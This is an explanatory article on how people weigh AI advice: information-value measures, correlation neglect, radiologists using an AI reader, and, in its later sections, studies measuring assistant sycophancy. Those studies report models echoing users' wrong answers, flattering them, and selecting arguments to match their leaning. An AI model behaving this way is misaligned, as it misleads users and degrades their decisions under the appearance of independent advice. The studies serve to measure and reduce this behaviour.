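Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 60. The user switches to the assistant's answer on 40% of those 60, and on 20% of the 40 where the assistant is wrong. The user then has 24 + 32 = 56 correct answers. Always switching would give 60, even though it requires no attempt to tell good advice from bad. If the assistant were right on only 40 of the 100, always switching would give 40 correct answers, while switching at the original rates would give 64.

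Whether users would gain more from following advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice depends on the task. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues compared, when correct advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it only 34% of the time. In one dataset, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done much better by following it more often. In another, about the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Those users were already about as ready to accept the AI's advice as to reject it, so to improve substantially they would have needed to judge better when it was correct.

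The distinction also applies to numerical estimates. In Zonca and colleagues' study, participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but they adjusted for differences in accuracy only about a third as much as they should have. They fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when they had the best adviser, by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points when the adviser was as accurate as they were.

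*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing users more of an AI system's reasoning helps them tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photos, from its specifications and from both together, and the researchers chose the cars so that its overall verdict was right 75% of the time. All participants saw the overall verdict and, depending on their group, the separate photo and specification verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

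| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Accuracy (last column) was highest with the fullest display because it made people follow the AI more often and most of the advice was correct. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice barely changed, from 12 percentage points with the plainest display to about 13 with the fullest. If the AI had been right on only a quarter of the cars and participants had followed it at the same rates, switching from the plainest display to the fullest would have lowered their accuracy from 50% to 46%. Even with the fullest display, participants did worse than the 75% they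 would have scored by following every verdict.

When the two verdicts disagreed, showing them separately changed almost nothing. On cars where they agreed, showing them raised the rate of following correct advice from 71% to 80%, but cut the rate of overriding wrong advice from 38% to 25%. Agreement did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

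Participants were randomly assigned, so the displays probably caused the differences between groups. But Mishra and colleagues did not record initial answers, so the study can't show how often participants changed their minds. Each participant also saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed a small improvement in spotting errors.

### Discounting an assistant that echoes its user

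Advice that consists of the user's own figure plus noise deserves no weight, so ignoring it is not egocentric. But advice can lean towards the user's figure and still add information. Suppose an assistant makes an independent estimate as accurate as the user's, then reports the midpoint between the two. The formula gives this advice a weight of 1, because the assistant has already done the averaging. A user who moved only halfway towards it would give the assistant's own estimate a weight of a quarter. The two kinds of advice therefore deserve weights of 0 and 1, even if they are equally close to the user's figure.

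*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models a different kind of leaning, in which the assistant has real evidence but shifts its message towards the side the user already favors. Users who know the size of the shift can subtract it and use the rest, so advice brings people who favor opposite sides closer together. Users who underestimate the shift mistake part of it for evidence that supports their side, so they converge less. In this model, the right response is to subtract the shift before deciding how much weight to give the advice, because giving the advice less weight would also discard some of the evidence.

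Users can't make that correction if the assistant echoes them on only some questions and they can't tell which. Suppose the user's estimates are typically 10 days off. On half the questions, the assistant gives an independent estimate that is equally accurate. On the other half, it repeats the user's figure with a random change, typically of 10 days. If the user has to give all the assistant's answers the same weight, the best weight is one-third. If the assistant echoes the user on 80% of questions, the best weight falls to 0.17. A weight of 0.39 would be discounting if the advisor were equally accurate and always independent, but it is too high for either of these assistants.

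## Marginal information value: what the advice tells a user who already has a view

Marginal information value measures how much advice adds to the user's own answer. It is the gain in payoff available to an ideal decision-maker who has both the advice and the user's answer, compared with having the answer alone. The weight that the advice deserves doesn't measure this gain. Calculating the gain requires a payoff function, a set of questions with known outcomes, and a record of each user's answer before the advice.

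### Definition

A signal can be anything a decision-maker observes, such as a forecast, a test result or another person's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome, and picks the decision with the highest expected payoff given the signal they see. The signal's value is their expected payoff with it minus their highest expected payoff without it.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a payoff function with an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none otherwise. If it rains on 30% of days, someone with no other information does best to leave the umbrella at home, losing an average of 30 points a day. Suppose also that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that rain follows 50%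 of the cloudy mornings and 10% of the clear ones. Someone who takes the umbrella only on cloudy mornings loses an average of 25 points on those days and 10 on the others, or 17.5 overall. Looking at the sky is therefore worth 12.5 points a day.

A weather app that reports only whether the sky is cloudy is also worth 12.5 points a day on its own, but it is worth nothing to someone who has already looked up. A subtraction captures the difference:

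marginal information value = value(user's answer and advice) − value(user's answer)

Guo and colleagues call this agent-complementary information value. An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), called it information gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the same difference with losses instead of payoffs. The versions otherwise differ only in what represents the user. Guo and colleagues use the recorded decision, reasoning that any information people use should show up in their decisions. Amin and colleagues use the user's information, which is closer to what matters but which nobody can observe directly.

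The unit depends on the payoff function. Under log loss, which scores a stated probability by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the truth. This is the number of bits by which the signal reduces uncertainty, if the logarithm has base 2. Writing Y for the truth, H for the user's answer and A for the advice, the marginal information value becomes

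I(Y; H, A) − I(Y; H) = I(Y; A | H)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or what the advice reveals about the truth to someone who already has the user's answer.

The baseline is the user's answer, not everything the user could have looked up. The difference matters, for example, when an assistant bases its advice only on a project plan that the manager also has. An ideal reader of the plan would learn nothing from that advice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* for any prediction or explanation that a model calculates from information the decision-maker already has. But real managers miss details in a plan, and advice that draws on those details can still add value to the manager's answer.

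### Two assistants that are right 70% of the time

Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely in advance, and is right 70% of the time. An assistant that copies the user's answers is also right 70% of the time, but its marginal information value is zero under any payoff function because the user's answer already determines the advice.

Another assistant is also right 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the user's. Out of 100 questions, the two are both right on 49, both wrong on 9, and disagree on 42. An ideal decision-maker takes the shared answer when they agree. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so any way of choosing between them gives 21 correct answers on average. The total is 49 + 21 = 70, the same as the user would have scored alone.

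Even so, the independent advice is informative. When the user and the assistant agree, their answer is right in 49 of 58 cases (84%). When they disagree, the user's chance of being right falls to 50%. This difference helps whenever the user can act on it, for example by passing hard questions to a specialist. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and passing the question on scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Without advice, the user never reaches that level and should pass every question on. With the independent assistant, the user can answer the 58 questions on which they agree and score 49 − 27 = 22 points.

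| Payoff function | User alone | With the copying assistant | With the independent assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forced choices that are correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Points per question if the user may pass | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Squared error of a stated probability | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Remaining uncertainty, in bits | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The marginal information value of the independent assistant is therefore 0.10 bits, 0.22 points per question, or zero, depending on the payoff function. It is zero for a forced choice with equal stakes, where the user has to act whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 50%. The independent advice has some value at every other threshold between 16% and 84%. An evaluation that only counts correct answers can miss this information entirely.

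An assistant that is less accurate than the user can still add information. If an independent assistant is right 60% of the time, its agreement with the user raises the user's chance of being right from 70% to 78%, enough to exceed the 75% threshold.

Accuracy alone can also understate how much advice adds to what a user already knows. Amin and colleagues prove that the marginal value of advice can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards. In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is justified at 83.1% but not at 6.5%, the two sources together would change some treatment decisions, though neither would alone.

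In the extreme case, two signals that are useless separately give the answer when combined. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins landed the same way up, and the user has seen one coin and the assistant the other. Neither can do better than guessing, but someone who knows both results can answer with certainty.

### Estimating it from data

In practice, nobody knows exactly how often each combination of answer, advice and outcome occurs, so researchers have to estimate it. Guo and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

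1. Collect cases with the user's answer before the advice, the advice itself, and the true outcome.
2. Train two predictors of the outcome, one from the user's answer alone and one from the answer and the advice together.
3. For each case, find the decision with the best expected payoff according to each predictor.
4. Score both decisions against the true outcome and average the difference.

With enough data from the independent assistant above, the predictor without the advice would always give the user's answer a 70% chance of being right, so the best decision would always be to pass. The predictor with the advice would give it an 84% chance when the user and the assistant agree and a 50% chance when they disagree. The best decision would then be to answer only when they agree, which is about 58 questions in every 100, and the average difference would be about 0.22 points. For the copying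 assistant, both predictors would always give 70%, so the difference would be zero.

Researchers have to test the predictors on cases left out of training, because the predictor that sees the advice has an extra input and will look better on its own training data even if the advice is noise. They use cross-validation, which trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats with a different part held out each time. They should also check calibration, because the algorithm treats the predictions as true probabilities. In a calibrated predictor, outcomes with a predicted probability of 84% happen about 84% of the time.

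Advice in the form of text makes overfitting worse. If every reply is worded differently, a predictor can memorize which reply went with which outcome, and the advice will look perfect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* addresses this by sorting the raw signals into a limited number of groups, then keeping the grouping that performs best on new data without performing much better on the training data. For instance, researchers could sort an assistant's replies by the figure they recommend. This makes the estimate more reliable but leaves out any information in the discarded wording, such as a warning about one risky supplier.

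Researchers also may not know which payoff function their users face. For example, a doctor may worry more about missing a disease in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues therefore use a strict comparison from the statistician David Blackwell, which counts one signal as more informative than another only if its value is at least as high under every payoff function. For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the signals at every threshold for acting is enough. They tested five image models that predicted heart problems from chest X-rays, with blood tests as the true outcome. The models were about equally accurate, but one had the highest value at every threshold. Each model also held at least 20% of the total available information value that was missing from the radiologists' written reports.

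### Two equally accurate advisors for house prices

Guo and colleagues tested whether people benefit more from an AI with a higher marginal information value. They had 421 people in the United States each guess the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Four features, such as living area and year of construction, were easy to understand. The researchers disguised the other two, year of remodeling and quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", and rescaled their values so that participants could make little use of them.

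One AI used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that participants understood. Both were off by about 14% on average, but the algorithm estimated that ideal use of the six-feature AI's predictions would cut the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature AI.

One group of participants saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it. A third group saw all of this, with highlights on the features through which the AI added the most information to people's own guesses.

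| What participants saw | Error reduction with the six-feature AI | Error reduction with the four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 6.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Prediction and feature effects | 5.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Prediction, feature effects and highlights | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |
| All groups combined | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI with more complementary information led to greater improvements. The data support this only for participants who saw the highlights (p < 0.001). Across all groups, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555), and without highlights the four-feature AI did slightly better. Participants who saw only a price probably couldn't tell whether the AI had information they lacked, so they treated the two AIs similarly.

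The actual gains are also larger than the estimates of marginal information value, about three times as large for the four-feature AI. This is possible because the measure is an upper limit only on improvement over ideal use of the participant's own guess. If people habitually guess too low, the ideal decision-maker corrects for that before seeing any advice, while a real participant may need the AI's prediction to do it. The assistant that always adds three weeks helps the manager in the same way. The experiment had no group that revised its guesses without advice, so part of the gain could also come from answering a second time, known as a reconsideration effect.

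Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which 1,088 people did four tasks with AI advice. The marginal information value was highest for a task about art, and people improved most on that task. But they improved more than twice as much on a task about cities, where the value was lowest, as on one about census data, where it was higher. Four tasks are too few to show how well the measure predicts actual gains.

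### Overlap and correlation neglect

Amin and colleagues attribute low marginal value to overlap, the share of the assistant's evidence that the user already has. In their model, there are many pieces of evidence, all equally reliable and with independent errors. The user and the assistant each see some of the pieces and report their average.

Suppose a manager has ten pieces of evidence about how long a project will take, counting general experience as one. Each piece alone is typically off by 10 days, for an expected squared error of 100. The average of all ten has an expected squared error of 10. An assistant offers an estimate based on five pieces, four of which the manager already has, so the overlap is 0.8. Using the advice optimally would lower the expected squared error to 9.7. The manager can't get the full benefit of the new piece because the assistant's estimate combines it with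 the four old ones in a single number.

Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as separate evidence when they rest on the same evidence. A manager who does this counts the four shared pieces twice, as if there were 15 separate pieces. Each shared piece gets a weight of 2/15 in the final estimate, and each of the other seven gets 1/15. The expected squared error is 100 times the sum of the squared weights, or 100 × (4 × 4 + 7) ÷ 225 = 10.2. The manager would have done better without the advice, even though it contained new information.

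| Evidence behind the assistant's estimate | Squared error with ideal use | Squared error with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 pieces, 4 already known | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| 10 pieces, 8 already known | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 pieces, none already known | 6.7 | 6.7 |

In this model, advice always helps a user with correlation neglect if the overlap is below one-half. Above one-half, it helps only if the assistant has enough evidence. The minimum is the number of pieces of evidence the user has times (2 × overlap − 1), which here is 10 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 6. The advice therefore harms the user if the assistant has five pieces and helps somewhat if it has ten.

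An assistant can improve without overlapping less with what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues show that if it gathers more evidence at random from the same pool, the share that the user already knows stays about the same. Random gathering is a strong assumption. Developers could instead train an assistant to look for what its users tend to miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

They also prove a general accounting rule for squared error and log loss:

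actual gain = marginal information value − penalty for misuse

The penalty measures how far the user's decisions are from ideal. For the assistant with five pieces, it is 0.5, so the gain is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The rule assumes that users make ideal use of their own information when they decide alone, but participants in the house-price experiment apparently did not.

Correlation neglect does more damage when the advice is a pure copy. In the 70% example, a user who mistakes the copying assistant for an independent one will believe that every answer has an 84% chance of being correct. They will stop passing questions on and answer them all, losing 0.2 points per question when they would have broken even alone.

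Informative advice can also make a perfectly rational user's decisions worse, if it leads them to do less research themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who sees the advice, decides how much effort to spend on further research, and then acts. The paper's example is a doctor choosing whether to treat a patient whose condition could be mild, severe or of a kind that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor is uncertain enough to order tests. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip them, even though the tests would have led to better treatment decisions. The doctor is still better off overall, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy, but the patient may not be.

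Chen and colleagues prove that more informative advice cannot make decisions worse when there are only two possible states of the world. With three or more states it can, and as the advice gradually becomes more informative, the quality of decisions may first fall and then rise. Marginal information value leaves out this effect because it takes the user's own information as given.

### Radiologists with an AI reader

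Radiologists and the AI systems that assist them often look at the same image, so their evidence overlaps. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists, most of them paid to take part, assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The radiologists used a slider to give a probability for each possible finding. Some of them assessed the same patients with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

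The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Combining its predictions statistically with the radiologists' unaided probabilities gave a score of 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI's predictions did not contain, and most of them had a good deal to gain from those predictions.

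In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists' probabilities ended up 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Access to clinical history did help, reducing their average deviation from the reference diagnosis by 4%. In the abstract of the 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that AI predictions do not "uniformly" help. In the latest version, they wrote more plainly that the predictions do not improve performance on average.

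The average combines gains and losses. The AI's confident predictions that a finding was absent helped, and its uncertain predictions did harm. Extra information cannot lower the expected accuracy of someone who uses it ideally, so the radiologists must have misused it. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists updated their probabilities. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88; ideally, both weights would be 1. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

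Treating the AI as independent can send people in the wrong direction, whereas giving it too little weight only makes them move less far in the right direction and so could not have caused the harm. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 20%. Taken alone, that is a reason for suspicion, because it is higher than the 10% base rate. But suppose the radiologist has already estimated 60% from the same image, and the AI usually gives about 70% for images that look this bad to a radiologist. The 20% is then reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI as a separate source will raise it instead.

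Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how this mistake would affect them. The changes below are in the gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference diagnosis (0 or 1). This gap averaged about 0.22 over the whole experiment.

| Where treating the AI as independent leads | Share of assessments | Actual change in the gap | Change with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
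| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost nothing, while ideal use would have reduced the gap by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the two sources better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions.

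The reference diagnosis was the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts. The main results held when the reference was constructed in several other ways. The analysis of how radiologists updated was not preregistered, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the findings carry over to generative AI. Their system showed a probability without any argument for it, whereas a conversational assistant could explain which parts of its evidence the user already has.

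### Limits of the measure

A high marginal information value shows only that the advice could improve a user's decisions. Guo and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the value available from all the recorded information, and people's unaided judgments held about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their final judgments held about 30%, so they lacked more than half the value of the information people had seen.

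The measure also needs outcomes to score decisions against, and many questions people bring to an assistant have none, such as how much of a prize to give to charity. In other cases the outcome is known only for some decisions. A biopsy shows whether a patient has a disease, but if the doctor decides against one, the answer may never be known. An estimate based only on patients who had biopsies measures the advice's value for those patients, and the advice may be worth more or less for the others.

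The recorded answer may leave out some of what the user knows, which can make advice look more informative than it is. Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time is 85% sure of half their answers and 55% sure of the rest, but the researchers record only "yes" or "no". The assistant notices hesitant wording in the user's questions and tells the user which answers are doubtful. An ideal decision-maker given the recorded answers and this advice would answer only the confident half and earn 0.5 × (0.85 − 3 × 0.15) = 0.20 points per question. That is nearly as much as the independent assistant adds, although the user has learned nothing. If the researchers had asked for a probability, the measured value would have been zero.

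Recording too little of what the user knew beforehand can also make researchers underestimate the advice. In the two-coin example, the user might guess "same" without revealing how their own coin landed. The assistant's report about the other coin would then add no measured value to that guess, even though it would tell the user the answer. Researchers can reduce both errors by recording more before the advice arrives. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used each radiologist's probabilities for several findings as a proxy for what the radiologist had seen in the image. The user's reasons would reveal still more, but because they are text, using them brings back the problem of overfitting.

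## How the user's own view enters the assistant's answer

People often tell advisors what they already think, partly because it makes a good impression. In five studies with 6,981 participants, Reif and colleagues found that people who wanted to seem capable and hard-working were more likely to include their own estimate when they asked for advice, while people who wanted to avoid influencing the advisor were less likely to. Advisors thought better of people who included an estimate, but the final decisions were less accurate, according to Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes.

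The Program on Negotiation's *Seeking Advice from Others* gives an example from the study's Reddit posts about personal finance. Someone asked how large a down payment to make on a car, and whether $4,000 was enough. If $4,000 is too low, it will probably pull the replies down, and averaging the asker's figure with the replies can't cancel an error they share. In the experiments, people who included more extreme figures received less accurate advice. The article suggests telling the advisor that you have a figure in mind but want to hear theirs first, which shows that you have thought about the question without revealing your answer.

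Larrick (2026), in *Including anchors when seeking advice*, estimates that about a third of requests for advice include a number. He also points out that the second opinion, the first one after the person's own, adds the most accuracy. If all opinions are equally accurate and independent, averaging two removes half the squared error of one, and adding a third opinion removes only another sixth. People who tell their first advisor their own figure therefore weaken the opinion that could have helped them most.

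Forming your own view before asking for advice, as is often recommended, makes the problem worse. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in two studies with 2,109 participants that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to reveal their view to the advisor. In judge-advisor experiments where participants chat freely with an assistant, asking for an initial answer makes them think first, so they may reveal their view more often than in ordinary use.

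### The survival-ranking experiment

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how users' mistakes carry over into an assistant's advice. They gave four survival scenarios to each of 60 people, who were 50 years old on average and had little experience of chatbots. In each scenario, participants imagined an emergency and, working alone, ranked a list of items by how much each would help them survive. They then discussed the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o and submitted a revised ranking.

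The researchers scored each ranking by how well its top six places matched an expert ranking. The highest places counted most, and a perfect score was 1. The researchers did not show GPT-4o the expert ranking. Another model, GPT-5.2, extracted the assistant's recommended ranking from the conversations.

Participants who started with worse rankings received worse advice. For each 0.10 by which a participant's initial score was lower, the advice scored about 0.05 lower (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.08). Participants' initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items (items outside the expert selection). For each additional wrong item in the initial ranking, the assistant's recommendation contained about 0.25 more wrong items (0.05 to 0.48).

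When the assistant repeated more of a participant's wrong items, both its advice and the participant's final ranking scored lower. The result for advice is partly true by definition, because wrong items lower the score wherever they come from. The result for final rankings is more informative, with scores about 0.09 lower when the assistant repeated all of a participant's wrong items than when it repeated none.

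Koyuturk and colleagues also tested whether training would help. Between the second and third scenarios, all participants watched a video about AI that warned them about sycophancy. A control group of 28 then received five general guidelines for writing prompts. The other 32 learned five strategies against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

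With the special training, the odds that the assistant repeated a participant's wrong item at the same rank were about three-quarters lower than in the control group. The training did not reduce the overall share of participants' wrong items that the assistant repeated. The abstract describes the drop in same-rank copying as an improvement in the advice, but participants' final rankings did not measurably improve. The control group had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the warning itself.

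The link between bad rankings and bad advice is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign participants their initial rankings. Some scenarios may have been harder for both the participants and GPT-4o. The researchers adjusted for the scenario when they analyzed final rankings, but they describe no such adjustment for advice quality. GPT-4o may also share some common misconceptions about survival and make the same mistakes without seeing a participant's ranking. The sample was small, and GPT-4o is several generations old. The researchers would have needed to know what GPT-4o recommends without seeing the participants' rankings to measure how much those rankings changed its advice.

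### Asking with and without the user's view

Researchers can find this out by asking an assistant the same question in separate conversations, with and without the user's view. For numerical answers, they can then use the weight-of-advice formula with the roles reversed:

weight of the user's view = (answer with the view − answer without it) ÷ (user's view − answer without it)

Suppose the assistant estimates 12 weeks from the project plan alone, but 10 weeks when the manager mentions expecting 8. The weight on the manager's estimate is (10 − 12) ÷ (8 − 12), or 0.5. *Human aversion?* (2025) similarly calculated how much weight ChatGPT-4, acting as the judge, gave to predictions from a human and from a machine.

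Like the original, the reversed formula fails when the two starting answers match or nearly match. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so researchers need to repeat both versions and compare the averages. They should also vary the stated view, since an assistant that changes its answer to 10 weeks when the user says 8 might not change it at all when the user says 30.

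When an assistant answers in words, researchers can compare its replies to different wordings of a prompt. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell*. They paired each of 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, with ten statements that affirmed or denied the same claim. Some statements just made the assertion, while others presented it as something that "I" or "the user" believed or was convinced of. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, and two models graded the replies for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

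Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. The researchers report that replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, although the median score was only 1 out of 15. "I am convinced" drew slightly more sycophancy than "I believe", and both drew more than a plain assertion. The scores don't measure how far the models' conclusions moved, because a flattering reply can reach the same conclusion as a blunt one. A user who makes a statement also isn't asking for a verdict, so a model may have less reason to give a critical one.

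Dubois and colleagues then had models turn statements into questions before answering them. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another saw only the question, much as advisors in the classic experiments did not hear the judge's opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary also recommends that users ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it. Phrasing the belief as a question isn't enough for numerical estimates, because "Is eight weeks enough?" still contains the manager's figure.

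In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Parikh asked them yes-or-no questions about 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow and which job offer to accept, and asked about both options each time to cancel out any preference the model already had. When the user said they had settled on an option before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

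The models' answers therefore depended on the user's input, but this doesn't prove that the models were sycophantic. An owner's decision to name their cat Luna is a fairly good reason to think Luna is the better name for it, whereas a user's decision to take a job is a much weaker reason to think that job is the better one.

The effect also depended on the user's wording. Many newer models agreed less after "Luna is the better choice, right?" than after a neutral question. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points with "right?" but rose by 14 points with "maybe?". A model that agrees less after "right?" is still not independent of the user, because its answer changes with how the user asks.

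This appears to contradict Dubois and colleagues, who found more sycophancy when users sounded more certain. Parikh suggests that the models respond to the "right?" construction itself, since the models that resist it still agree more when the user simply states a preference. The methods also differ, because one study graded full replies and the other counted one-word answers. Part of the "maybe?" effect may come from the word's meaning, since a model can say both that Luna might be better and that Willow might be better without contradicting itself.

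The choice of neutral question matters as well. Parikh used three wordings, with these average results:

| Neutral question | Agreement with neutral question | Agreement with "right?" | Agreement with "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

A researcher who used only the third wording would conclude that "right?" makes models 17 points less agreeable. With the second wording, the average effect almost disappears. Researchers who report how much the user's view changed an answer therefore need to report the question they used without that view, and preferably test several versions of that question.

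An assistant can also give the same verdict with different arguments. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found similar average levels of sycophancy, with no upward trend over time. A formula that compares only the final figures or verdicts would miss this dependence on the user's view.

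### When the user's view is evidence

Asking the assistant the same question with and without the manager's view shows how much the answer changes, but not how much it should change. Some change may be justified, because the manager's estimate can itself be evidence.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, and varied the source of the claim. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Whether the models expected the user to see the answer made little difference, which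 counts against the idea that they agreed only to please the user.

The results also show why less dependence on the user is not always better. In a further test, half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, adopting 21% of suggestions from users compared with 78%, but it also adopted far fewer suggestions from a source described as reliable (27% compared with 98%). Instructions against sycophancy lowered adoption from both sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87) across the four models and the instructions tested.

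*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates the effect of evidence from the effect of who presents it. In the first condition, the user challenges the model's answer without giving a reason. In the second, the model receives a reference note with relevant evidence. In the third, the user presents the same evidence as their own claim. A good assistant should keep a correct answer in the first condition and change a wrong one in the other two.

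Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, combine a third-party comparison with Bayes' rule, the rule for how a consistent reasoner updates a probability on new evidence. They first ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should reach once it has the evidence, and compare this with the probability it states in three versions of the prompt. The first version contains no opinion, the second says a named person expects the outcome, and the third says the user expects it.

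Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It says that an early concession has a 60% chance of occurring if a deal is coming and a 30% chance otherwise. After an early concession, the probability of a deal should be

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

Suppose the model puts the chance of a deal at 55% when given no opinion, 58% when told that someone called Emma expects a deal, and 65% when told that the user does. The first three points of the increase are its response to anyone's opinion, and the other seven are an extra response to the opinion being the user's. Comparing only the answers with and without the user's view would combine the two.

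Atwell and colleagues measure these shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. They tested models on conversations, moral judgments and cultural norms. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Shift when another person holds the belief | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.04 | 1.16 |
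| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's combined shift would move a 50% probability to about 54%, while Llama's would move it to 76%. The extra shift towards the user was statistically significant in all four models, but most of GPT-4o mini's movement also occurred when the belief belonged to someone else.

The researchers also report that a shift towards the user usually increased a model's error relative to Bayes' rule when the model had already moved too far, and reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. This is mostly arithmetic, since moving further in the same direction worsens an answer that is already too high and usually improves one that is too low. In the negotiation example, the user's opinion moves the model from 55% to 65%, which is closer to the correct 67%, but for the wrong reason, because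 the 67% comes from the concession alone.

BASIL cannot fully determine how much weight the user's view deserves, because its Bayesian benchmark includes the evidence in the prompt but not any information the user's opinion might add. The comparison with a third party corrects for this only if both people's opinions are equally informative. That is plausible when they judge a stranger's behavior, but a manager's estimate of their own project should usually count for more than a third party's. The tests also used small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

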